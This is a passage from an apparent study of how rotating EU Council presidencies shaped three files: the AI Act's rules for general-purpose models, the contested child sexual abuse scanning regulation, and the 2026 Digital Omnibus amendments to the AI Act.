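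The main test for systemic risk is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. Each operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on two numbers with decimals. If training took more than 10^25 of these, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

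A worked example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that one AI chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, which is roughly what the best chips of 2023 could sustain:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds of chip time, or about 290,000 chip-days

A company with 10,000 such chips would cross the agreed threshold in 29 days. To cross the Council's 10^26, it would have needed 290 days, or ten times as many chips to do it in the same time. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its best model at the time, but common estimates put it at around 2 × 10^25 operations. By those estimates, the agreed threshold would cover GPT-4, while the Council's would probably have covered no model then on sale.

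Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data and the number of business users. Having 10,000 business users, which would have triggered the extra duties under the Council's mandate, became one factor among several. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also change the threshold, which matters for how durable the rules are.

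The text changed a great deal in seven weeks.

| | Spain's options, 17 October | Spain's draft mandate, 28 November | Agreement, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties begin at | A compute threshold still to be set, or wide use of a system | 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Who must evaluate models | All developers | All developers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
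| Outside testers and audits | Required for the most capable models | Not required | Not required |
| Codes | Voluntary code on managing risk, endorsed by the Commission | Approved code is one way to comply | Approved code is one way to comply, with the Commission able to set rules instead |

The rules on models would apply 12 months after the law entered into force. Models already on the market when those rules took effect would have two more years to comply. The bans would apply after six months, most other rules after 24, and the rules for AI in products that EU law already regulated after 36.

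### Belgium and the last objections

Belgium took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2024 with a political agreement on the AI Act but no finished text. Officials still had to rewrite the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, to match the agreement. Several governments tried to use this stage to change the substance. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv, a news site covering EU policy, that they had little room to do so because the articles were already fixed.

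The Belgian presidency presented the final text at a technical meeting on 24 January. Most governments kept their reservations, saying they had not had time to read it properly. Two days later Belgium put it on the ambassadors' agenda for 2 February and refused to reopen the text. Bertuzzi calls this a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice. The tight schedule left the lawyers time to polish the wording and left less time for lobbying.

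France, which wanted a lighter law, led the resistance. It tried to delay the vote and looked for enough allies to win changes or reject the deal. Germany and Italy were also lukewarm about the rules for models. Austria wanted a stricter law because it thought the police exceptions were too broad and the data protection safeguards too weak. The four governments could still have stopped the text together, because votes against count the same whatever the reason.

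The group broke up in the last week of January. Volker Wissing, the liberal minister responsible for digital policy in Germany, was isolated within his own coalition and dropped his objections. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* cites a spokesman who said the ministry had asked the Commission to clarify how the law treated AI in medical devices. Without Germany, France needed to win over several more governments to block the law. France, Italy and Austria have about 30% of the EU's population on the 2026 figures, and even with Romania they would have fallen just short of the 35% required.

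Italy had less to defend because it had no leading AI start-up. It held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important subject, and Bertuzzi reports that it wanted to avoid a row. The French government was also divided. Its economy ministry opposed the deal, but its culture ministry wanted the copyright rules and its interior ministry was pleased with the police exceptions. France finally agreed to support the text "with strict conditions".

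The ambassadors unanimously approved the political agreement on the AI Act on 2 February 2024. The Council of the EU's official record lists statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission. The Slovak Republic (2024) asked the Commission to clarify the definition of AI further, in line with work in international organisations. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, the text changed little at the last minute. The concessions were promises by the Commission to set up expert groups on how the AI Act fits with other laws, to write the template for the training summary with business secrets in mind, and to keep the law up to date with the technology.

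The Parliament adopted the text on 13 March, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. France and Austria attached statements to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2024). France asked for flexible implementation, particularly of the criteria for classifying general-purpose models, the issue on which it had lost in December. Austria wrote that the exceptions for live biometric identification were "too far-reaching", and that emotion recognition and biometric sorting should have been banned.

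### What the Spanish and Belgian chairs contributed

Developers of general-purpose models have binding duties mainly because the Parliament insisted on them. Its members had demanded these duties since June 2023 and stayed united when three of the largest governments wanted them dropped. The Council's 2022 text would have left the content of these duties to the Commission, and if the Council had decided alone in November 2023, it would probably have settled for codes of conduct. The Commission proposed much of the compromise between the two positions, and the final terms are closer to its text than to any other.

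France, Germany and Italy lost the main argument but won on many of the details. Between October and December, outside testing, independent audits and the separate tier for widely used systems were dropped, and only the most capable models still had to be evaluated. The other governments might have dropped some of this anyway, since Spain's October options were an opening outline that no one had yet agreed to. Still, the timing suggests that the joint paper was the main cause.

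Spain's clearest influence on the content of the rules was the tiered structure, although officials of the other institutions may have helped to design it. The structure was in the presidency's options in October, survived the opposition in November, and is in the law. It does not appear to have been a Spanish national interest, because nothing Spain had published before its term pointed that way. It probably appealed to Spain, which as chair was looking for a deal, because both sides could accept a rule that burdened only a few companies.

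The threshold is the better evidence that holding the chair mattered. The ambassadors' mandate set it at 10^26, but Spain agreed to 10^25. Governments that had not taken part in the talks could then only approve or reject the whole agreement. This resembles the advantage Vaznonytė sees for chairs in trilogues. The Parliament had pushed for an even lower figure, so Spain may simply have conceded what was needed for a deal, but a presidency that shared the French view could have refused or let the talks run into the new year.

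Both chairs influenced the timing of the negotiations more than the text, as Häge's work on scheduling would predict. Spain took twelve disputed subjects through the ambassadors in three days and kept the negotiators in talks until they finished. It also faced a deadline, because the Parliament would hold its last full sessions in April 2024, before the June elections. If the talks had failed in December, Belgium would have had only a few weeks to reach a deal and have the lawyers check it.

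Belgium's contribution was to keep the rules for models almost unchanged. By fixing an early date for the vote and refusing amendments, it denied France the weeks it needed to find allies. A chair sympathetic to France could have allowed another month of discussion, and the law might then have missed the Parliament's last sessions before the elections. But Germany decided the vote by changing sides, and it did so because of an argument inside its own government, not because of Belgium. If Wissing's coalition partners had backed him, a fixed date would only have brought the defeat forward.

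## 2022 to 2026: one contested file under successive presidencies, the child sexual abuse regulation

Nine successive presidencies have worked on the child sexual abuse regulation, and some of those governments openly disagreed about it. This makes the file the closest thing to an experiment on what a presidency can change. The comparison is imperfect because each presidency knew why the previous draft had failed, and elections changed several governments during the period.

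The Commission proposed the regulation on 11 May 2022. Hosting and messaging services would have to assess how abusers might use them, reduce the risk, and report and remove child sexual abuse material. A new agency, the EU Centre, would check the reports and keep a database of verified material. Governments broadly accepted these parts but fought over Articles 7 to 11, on detection orders. These orders would let a court or an independent national authority make a service search its users' content, which could include the content of people not suspected of anything.

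An order could target abuse images already known to the authorities, new images, or grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. Software finds known images by comparing digital fingerprints with a database, and it rarely makes mistakes. For new images and grooming, software can only estimate whether the material is abusive. If a service carried a billion pictures a day, 1,000 of them illegal, software that found all of those but wrongly flagged one legal picture in 100,000 would flag about 11,000 pictures a day. About 10,000 of them would be legal.

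End-to-end encryption made the dispute worse because it lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, which means the service cannot search it. The usual proposal is client-side scanning, in which the app checks a picture on the user's phone before encrypting it. Supporters see this as a way to keep both encryption and detection. Critics reply that inspecting messages before they are sent defeats the purpose of encryption, and that criminals or governments could exploit the scanning system.

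Supporters also had a practical argument. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, said that up to 80% of investigations rely on reports from online services, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026). But the Council's own Legal Service had warned in April 2023 that general scanning of private messages could violate the essence of the right to privacy, so governments that voted for the orders risked having the EU's Court of Justice strike them down.

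The table shows what each presidency wanted and what happened. Cyprus and Ireland have negotiated with the Parliament under an agreed Council mandate, so they have had less freedom than the others.

| Presidency | Known preference | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, 2022 | No firm public position | Detection orders kept | Progress report |
| Sweden, 2023 | For detection orders | Detection orders kept | No agreement |
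| Spain, 2023 | For detection orders, and hostile to end-to-end encryption | Revised detection orders | Too little support in September and October |
| Belgium, 2024 | For detection orders | Scanning of images and links before sending, with the user's consent | Vote called off in June |
| Hungary, 2024 | For detection orders | Belgian model, with orders limited to known material | No majority in December |
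| Poland, 2025 | Against mandatory scanning | Voluntary scanning only | No majority |
| Denmark, July to October 2025 | For detection orders | Orders for high-risk services, including encrypted ones | Dropped before ministers met |
| Denmark, October to November 2025 | For detection orders | Permanent voluntary scanning | Mandate on 26 November |
| Cyprus, 2026 | Bound by the Council mandate | Separate rules for public and private content | Most chapters settled, detection open |
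| Ireland, 2026 | For scanning, and bound by the Council mandate | Voluntary scanning under "search plans" | No deal by early December |

### Drafts with mandatory scanning, 2022 to 2024

A law enforcement working party of police officials negotiated the file, rather than the telecommunications group that handled ePrivacy and the AI Act. The working party held 37 meetings on it before the Council had a position. Interior ministries mostly wanted detection orders, which may help explain why five presidencies kept them in the text.

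Czechia ended its presidency with a progress report. Sweden then took the law, which the Swedish commissioner Ylva Johansson had proposed, to the member states' ambassadors on 31 May 2023, but they did not reach agreement.

Spain then took over with the strongest known preference of any chair. In written comments that leaked that May, it had said that EU law should ideally stop companies based in the EU from using end-to-end encryption at all. The presidency did not help it much. By mid-September Spain knew it lacked the votes, and it proposed changes in a note of 10 October. Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material online, Spanish Presidency polls Member States* reports that several governments asked for more time when the ambassadors met three days later. Ministers did not reach a deal that month. Spain was steering the AI Act to an agreement that same autumn, so a lack of skill or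 effort probably does not explain the outcome.

In November 2023 the Parliament adopted its own position. It accepted mandatory orders, but only against specific users or groups under suspicion, with a judge's approval, and never in encrypted messages.

Belgium tried to address the privacy objection by requiring apps to ask users for consent before scanning the pictures, videos and links they wanted to send. Users who refused could still send text but not images or links. Opponents answered that consent means little if refusing it removes much of what the app does. Belgium planned to have ambassadors vote on the text on 20 June 2024 but called off the vote that day for lack of a majority.

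Hungary kept the Belgian model but limited the orders to known material, which software identifies most reliably. Ambassadors debated the scope of the orders on 4 September and ministers returned to the subject in December, again without a majority. By then three presidencies had softened the text in different ways, but the opposing member states had hardly changed their position.

### Germany and the blocking minority

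The reason lies largely in the population rule. Press reports before the Belgian vote expected Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Czechia and Austria to oppose the text or abstain. On the 2026 figures their shares add up as follows:

18.47 + 8.29 + 4.0 + 2.42 + 2.03 = about 35.2%

That is just over the 35% needed to block. Germany could not block the law alone, but the opponents could hardly do so without Germany, because the other four have only 16.7% and would reach about 32% even if France joined them.

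Each presidency therefore had to win over either Germany or nearly all the other opposing states. The Social Democrats, Greens and Liberals who governed Germany until 2025 had committed to protecting encryption. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that followed was less settled on the issue, which gave Denmark some hope.

### Two drafts in one Danish term

Poland, which opposed mandatory scanning, took over the Council presidency in January 2025 and removed the detection orders from the text, while letting services continue scanning voluntarily. This time the governments that wanted the orders rejected the text, because they thought a law without them would achieve little. Poland ended its presidency in June with a progress report.

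Denmark restored detection orders to the proposal on the first day of its presidency. High-risk services would have to detect known and new abuse images, including in encrypted apps, where scanning would happen on the phone with the user's consent. The text left out grooming, written messages and audio. It also exempted accounts that states use for national security, policing or the military, even though Denmark argued that the scanning was safe.

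On 8 October Denmark asked the ambassadors to prepare an agreement for ministers the following week. Germany came out against scanning without suspicion around the same time, and there was not enough support for an agreement. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) describes opposition from several member states, particularly Germany's objections to the orders.

In the note that followed, Denmark told the ambassadors on 30 October that the chances of agreeing on detection orders within a reasonable time "seem to be exhausted". According to the Council of the EU, Denmark attributed this to concerns about fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and to doubts about whether reliable detection technology exists. It proposed deleting Articles 7 to 11, making voluntary scanning permanent, and having the Commission later assess whether to propose detection orders again.

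After a brief discussion among the ambassadors, Denmark concluded that it had enough support to continue, according to Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*. To reassure the doubters, Denmark added a statement to the preamble that nothing in the law imposes a duty to detect. The decision was delayed by a week because a few governments were still waiting for their national parliaments, and the ambassadors approved the mandate on 26 November 2025.

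Denmark's term is the most useful part of the case because the draft changed under the same presidency. Denmark preferred mandatory scanning, but that version failed, and one with voluntary scanning passed seven weeks later.

It is harder to explain why Denmark got voluntary scanning through the Council when Poland, which had also proposed it, did not. Timing was part of the reason, since the temporary law that allowed such scanning was due to expire in April 2026. Agence Europe reports that some governments that wanted the text to go further accepted it because it secured voluntary detection for the long term. They had also just seen another attempt to introduce detection orders fail. It probably helped that Denmark had supported the orders itself, so it could convince their other supporters that there was nothing left to try more easily than a known opponent such as Poland could.

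The mandate kept Poland's idea, which Denmark had rejected in July, so by that measure Poland has a better claim to it than Denmark. But Poland had no majority for the idea during its own presidency.

### The temporary law lapses and returns

The temporary law that put pressure on governments in 2025 was needed because of a drafting oversight in a new telecoms code. Until December 2020, messaging services could scan for abuse images under the GDPR alone. The code then brought them under the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, which left voluntary scanning without a legal basis. The temporary law restored that basis from August 2021 as an exception to the directive. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people, use it. The EU extended it once, in April 2024, until April 2026.

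In December 2025 the Commission proposed a further two-year extension. The ambassadors agreed in January 2026, under the Cypriot presidency. On 11 March the Parliament voted for a shorter extension, to August 2027, and a much narrower exception. Cyprus held two trilogues within five days, but neither produced a deal. On 26 March the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the law expired on 3 April.

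Cyprus then used the chair's procedural power, though at the prompting of the Parliament's president. On 18 June Roberta Metsola urged national leaders to find an agreement at second reading. Four days later Cyprus asked the ambassadors whether the Council should adopt a formal position even though the Parliament had rejected the proposal. According to the Council of the EU, Cyprus itself warned that this would be "without precedent" in such circumstances and might make the permanent law harder to agree.

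The voting rules made a second reading attractive. At that stage the Council's text stands unless an absolute majority of the Parliament, then 360 votes, rejects or amends it, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). An expired law cannot be extended, so the Council rewrote the proposal as a new law with the old content. It used a written procedure to get the text to the Parliament before the summer break. heise online's *Partial victory with a catch* reported, citing people close to the talks, that Germany was among the governments driving this.

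On 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting the Council's text, but rejection needed 46 more votes. A similar result in March had been enough to defeat the extension. Members did have enough votes to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council accepted that change on 23 July. The revived law runs until 3 April 2028.

France agreed to avoid delaying the law, but recorded its "deep concern" about the exclusion, which it considered far too broadly worded (Council of the EU, *Abstimmungsergebnis*, 2026). The Council also stated that accepting the change did not bind it in the talks on the permanent law (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026).

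### The trilogues under Cyprus and Ireland

Those talks had begun on 9 December 2025, late in Denmark's term. The Parliament wants mandatory searches, but only of targeted users and with a judge's approval. The Council, after three years of arguing over whether to make searches mandatory, would keep them voluntary but let services search everyone's unencrypted messages.

Cyprus settled much of the rest. By late June negotiators had provisionally agreed on how services report abuse, on enforcement and on nearly all the rules for the EU Centre. They still disagreed over which authorities could order the removal or blocking of material, and over whether some messaging services must check users' ages.

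Cyprus proposed separate detection rules for public and private content. Authorities could order searches of publicly accessible content through a light procedure. Services could search private content on their own initiative if they notified the EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend a search. Orders covering private content would target specific users. The Parliament remained very critical of voluntary searches in private messages, even for known images, and the trilogue of 29 June ended without a deal on the subject.

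Ireland, whose programme promised progress on the file, returned to detection at the sixth trilogue on 29 September. It proposed that any search of private messages follow a "search plan" in which the service would describe its technology and safeguards against error. A search could cover specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, cites a document in which Germany's negotiators did not know what a search plan was and rejected the idea beforehand. The Council also insisted that services should not find less material than they do now, which is hard to reconcile with searching only suspects' messages. Negotiators agreed on the EU Centre's tasks but reached no agreement on private messages.

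By November Ireland was considering approaching the leaders of the Parliament's political groups, according to a leaked cable from Germany's mission in Brussels reported in Rudl (2026), *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. According to the cable, the Parliament's lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, had accepted compromises that the other groups' negotiators would not support. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said she was worried about a strategy of bypassing the negotiators.

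A further Irish proposal became public on 1 December. According to the German Bar Association, it would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association fears that this would permit client-side scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a package with both voluntary scanning and wider detection orders was under discussion.

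Ireland, as chair, appears to have reopened a settled point, though it may only have been writing down what other governments had asked for. In April Cyprus had expected an easy agreement on encryption because both sides' positions excluded encrypted messages from detection. But France had objected to the wording of that exclusion in the summer, and the Council had reserved its position. The governments' private comments that would settle the question are not public.

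Germany's role has also changed. In 2025 its opposition to compulsory scanning stopped Denmark's first draft, but in late 2026 heise online (2026) described the German government as pressing for broad voluntary scans. The interior ministry, run by the Christian Democrats, supports this, according to the campaign alliance Chatkontrolle Stoppen. The alliance has asked the Social Democratic justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, to hold the government to its earlier promise. Without Germany, opponents of voluntary scanning would find it hard to assemble a blocking minority in the Council, which leaves the Parliament as the main obstacle.

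The ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and Ireland hopes to finish at a trilogue on 8 December. Ireland is under pressure from both sides. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, urged the Irish government to reach a deal "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

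Ireland may have another reason to hurry. *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish activist site, cites an unnamed Brussels source who says that Lithuania, the next chair, does not intend to spend effort on the file. The evidence is thin, but a new chair could easily set the file aside. The temporary law gives services legal cover to scan unencrypted messages until April 2028, so governments no longer face the deadline that helped Denmark.

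## 2024 to mid-2026: Hungary, Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and the first changes to the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a month into Hungary's presidency. The Commission, its AI Office and the national authorities were now mostly responsible for applying it, so for the first time in three years the presidency had no AI Act text to negotiate. Less than sixteen months later, before most of the Act's rules applied, the Commission proposed to amend it.

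### How simplification reached the agenda

The change of direction came mostly from outside the rotating presidency. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, to report on Europe's economic weakness. Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness* in September 2024. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and listed the GDPR and the AI Act among the burdens on European firms.

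In October the European Council asked the EU institutions to act on Draghi's report and on an earlier one about the single market by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. On 8 November the leaders met in Budapest and called for "launching a simplification revolution". *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), repeats the phrase in its background to the later law.

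Although Hungary had made competitiveness its first priority, its role in the Budapest Declaration was much like Estonia's at the 2017 Tallinn summit. Hungary hosted a meeting on a subject the leaders had already taken up, and the president of the European Council was in charge of the text.

From February 2025 the Commission responded with "omnibus" packages, which amend several laws at once. By March 2026 there were ten, on subjects from sustainability to food safety, according to *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the business chamber EACCNY.

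### Poland, Denmark and the calls for delay

The Commission also began to drop unfinished laws. On 11 February 2025, during Poland's presidency, it announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive and ePrivacy Regulation. The directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped people harmed by AI to sue. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

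During Poland's presidency, the Commission decided to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU had also extended its product liability rules to software in October 2024, which weakened the case for a second liability law. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led on the directive in the Parliament, objected, but the decision belonged to the Commission, not the Polish presidency.

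Under Poland's presidency, the EU set a precedent for delaying a law quickly, before agreeing on what should replace it. The first omnibus included a "stop-the-clock" directive, which postponed sustainability duties for many companies while the institutions argued about the content of those duties. The Commission proposed it on 26 February 2025 and the Council adopted it on 14 April, less than seven weeks later.

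Requests to do the same for the AI Act soon followed. Poland raised the idea during its presidency. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause, and in early July the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission at first refused any pause. Denmark, which took over the presidency in July, also supported delaying parts of the law. In September, Draghi called for a halt to the next stage of the high-risk rules, and on 18 November France and Germany asked for a 12-month postponement. The Commission published the Digital Omnibus the next day.

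There were practical as well as political reasons for delay. Companies can show that they meet the AI Act by following harmonised standards, technical specifications written by European standards bodies. These standards were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. Without the standards, a firm selling exam-marking software would have to prove that its training data was good enough with no agreed test for this. The calls from governments probably affected how much the Commission offered and when, but the Commission would have needed to do something about the August 2026 date anyway.

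Denmark had six weeks left when the proposal arrived, enough to start the discussion and little more.

### What the Commission proposed

Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed that the rules start a set time after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

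The Commission would thus have controlled the starting date, and a company would have learned it only some months in advance.

Besides the delay, the proposal included other changes. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI, and the Commission and governments would instead encourage this "AI literacy". Companies that judged their own Annex III systems to be harmless would no longer have to register them in a public database. Developers could use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, to find bias where this was "necessary", not only where it was "strictly necessary". The AI Office would become the sole supervisor of certain AI systems.

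### Cyprus's drafts

Cyprus began work on the AI changes before its presidency started. The Council of the European Union's *Note by the incoming Cyprus Presidency on the proposal on Omnibus VII* (2025), which covers the AI part, is dated 18 December 2025. Officials discussed it on 9 January in a group set up for simplification files, rather than in the telecommunications working party that had handled the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act* reported that Cyprus wanted a negotiating mandate by March or April.

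Its first compromise text, which officials discussed on 30 January, restored the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data. The other governments replied with 226 pages of comments, and Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes what they wanted:

- **Sensitive data.** Only Sweden supported the Commission's article without reservation. Austria found even "strict necessity" too vague, and Portugal wanted companies to consult the data protection authorities every time.
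- **Registration.** Most governments wanted to keep it in a simpler form. Only France explicitly wanted to abolish it.
- **Dates.** Several governments disliked giving the Commission control of the start. Greece proposed December 2027 for all high-risk systems, and Czechia proposed August 2028.
- **AI literacy.** Austria, Poland and Bulgaria were willing to move at least part of the duty to governments and the Commission. Malta, Belgium, Spain and France wanted companies to keep it.

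Cyprus's second draft, in February, narrowed the AI Office's new powers. Its third, dated 5 March, included fixed dates and a list of cases that would stay with national authorities. On AI literacy, the one subject that really split the Council, the draft settled on shared responsibility, Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe in *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act*. The mandate that followed still leaned towards the Commission. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes it as a framework led by the Commission and governments, without a binding duty on companies.

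The third draft also lacked a ban on AI systems that make sexualised images of real people without their consent, which later became the best-known part of the law. In the weeks around New Year, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had made such images. France and Spain asked for a ban. Slovenia supported Spain but warned against duplicating existing laws, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of comments from 21 delegations. Cyprus left the ban out on 5 March, but it was in the mandate eight days later. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment later called the country a "strong and determined advocate" of the ban in *Provisional agreement reached on the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

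The ambassadors agreed that mandate on 13 March, nine weeks after the first meeting. The Council's press release said that governments had "broadly maintained the thrust" of the proposal, while Agence Europe had described the Council as moving further and further away from it. Both descriptions are fair, because the governments accepted the delay they had asked for and reversed much of the rest.

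### The dispute over products

The Parliament adopted its position in late March, and the first trilogue followed on 26 March. By 17 April officials had settled most of the text. The two sides had proposed identical dates for the high-risk rules, so the purpose of the law was no longer in dispute. The hardest remaining question was how the AI Act should treat products already covered by EU safety laws.

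Annex I of the AI Act lists those safety laws in two sections. The high-risk rules apply directly, alongside the safety law, to products under Section A, such as toys, lifts, medical devices and machinery. They mostly do not apply directly to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, so the EU has to write similar requirements into the safety law for each product, which may take years.

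The Parliament wanted to move all 12 laws in Section A to Section B. Supporters argued that companies would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of rules for one machine. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted lighter rules for industrial AI, and the German industrial company Siemens asked for an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, replied that moving all 12 would split the law into "twelve separate compliance logics" (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). Cyprus told the ambassadors that the move would largely exempt the sectors covered by these laws from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future.

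Cyprus instead proposed narrowing the definition of a "safety component" so that fewer systems would count as high-risk. Under the same package, the Commission could switch off AI Act duties wherever a product law already contained similar ones, and would publish guidance on combining the two sets of procedures.

In case the Parliament found this too little, Cyprus asked the ambassadors which of four positions they could support. The Council of the EU sets them out in its note of 17 April:

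- **Option A:** the package alone.
- **Option B:** the package, plus new work on technical standards to connect the AI Act with the product laws.
- **Option C:** the package, plus a clarification of which risks count, mainly for machinery and radio equipment.
- **Option D:** option C, plus moving some laws, for example the one on machinery, to Section B.

These were options for the governments to consider, not offers to the Parliament. On 22 April the ambassadors were in "near unanimous opposition" to moving any of the laws, but they gave Cyprus flexibility on the other points.

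The second trilogue began in Strasbourg on 28 April and broke down 12 hours later, at about two in the morning. In the note that the Council circulated on 30 April, Cyprus wrote that the Parliament had briefly seemed "on the verge of accepting" a "very generous" package. The Parliament complained that the Council was unwilling to compromise, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026). The Parliament was also divided. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, accused German conservatives of a "coup" with the far right, while Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who led the talks alongside Benifei, said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy.

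### The deal of 7 May

Cyprus's note of 30 April contained four new options. Options A to C would improve the package step by step. Option C, the widest of these, would let the Commission switch off overlapping requirements for AI systems and overlapping duties on companies, such as quality management. The Commission would have until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applied. Option D would move only the machinery law to Section B.

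Telecommunications ministers met informally in Cyprus the same day. Markus Richter, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, proposed moving only industrial regulation out of Section A. Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* lists Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the governments against the Parliament's wider demand. These seven countries have about 22% of the EU's population, so they would have needed another large country to block a narrower deal.

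The third trilogue started on 6 May, eight days after the failed one, and produced an agreement on 7 May after nine hours. The Council accepted the transfer of the machinery law but not of the other eleven laws. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* calls the machinery transfer a key German demand. Kokalari denied that it was a concession to Germany alone, since many European companies had complained about the rules for machines.

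The final law combines options C and D. It requires the Commission to use delegated acts to switch off overlapping duties, instead of the implementing acts in the April options. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act.

The AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery such as a camera system that stops a metal press when a worker's hand comes too close. Instead, the Commission has to add matching requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. If it does this well, the worker will be about as safe as before and the manufacturer will deal with one law.

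The ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that an Irish minister signed the law for the Council on 8 July, a week into Ireland's term.

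### What changed in the AI Act

The table compares the four versions.

| Subject | Commission proposal | Council mandate | Parliament position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of rules for high-risk uses (Annex III) | When standards are ready, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of rules for high-risk AI in products (Annex I) | When standards are ready, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
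| AI that makes sexual images without consent | No ban | Ban, also covering child sexual abuse material | Ban | Ban on both from 2 December 2026 |
| Supervision of systems built on the developer's own model | AI Office alone | AI Office alone, with listed exceptions | AI Office, but national authorities can step in if it does not act | AI Office alone, with listed exceptions; national authorities can ask it to act |
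| Products under safety laws | No transfer | No transfer, but Commission guidance | Transfer all 12 laws | Transfer the machinery law; Commission limits overlaps elsewhere |
| AI literacy | Task for governments and the Commission | Task for governments and the Commission | Softer duty on companies | Softer duty on companies, with public support |
| Registration of systems that companies judge harmless | Abolish | Keep | Keep | Keep, with fewer details |
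| Sensitive data for finding bias | Where necessary | Where strictly necessary | Where strictly necessary | Where strictly necessary |
| Machine-readable labels on content from existing generators | 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes for testing AI | No change (2 August 2026) | 2 December 2027 | Earlier than the Council's date | 2 August 2027 |

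The fixed dates are the latest the Commission had proposed. Companies therefore get the whole delay, 16 months for Annex III and 12 for products, even if the standards are ready early. They also know the date in advance, which they would not have under the Commission's version. A system on the market before the rules start is exempt from most of them unless its design changes significantly. Makers and users of high-risk systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

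The ban on sexual images covers only some AI systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text, prohibits companies from selling a system if its purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. A general image generator with good filters stays legal even if somebody occasionally gets round them. Users break the rule only if they set out to make such material. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

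Who supervises an AI system depends on whether the same company made the system and the model underneath it. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and its model, so the AI Office alone checks whether ChatGPT complies. If a small recruitment firm uses the same model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm's national authority checks the tool. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of platforms and search engines classed as very large under the Digital Services Act.

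The exceptions keep several areas with national authorities even where one company built both the model and the system:

- products under the safety laws in Annex I
- critical infrastructure
- systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- the administration of justice

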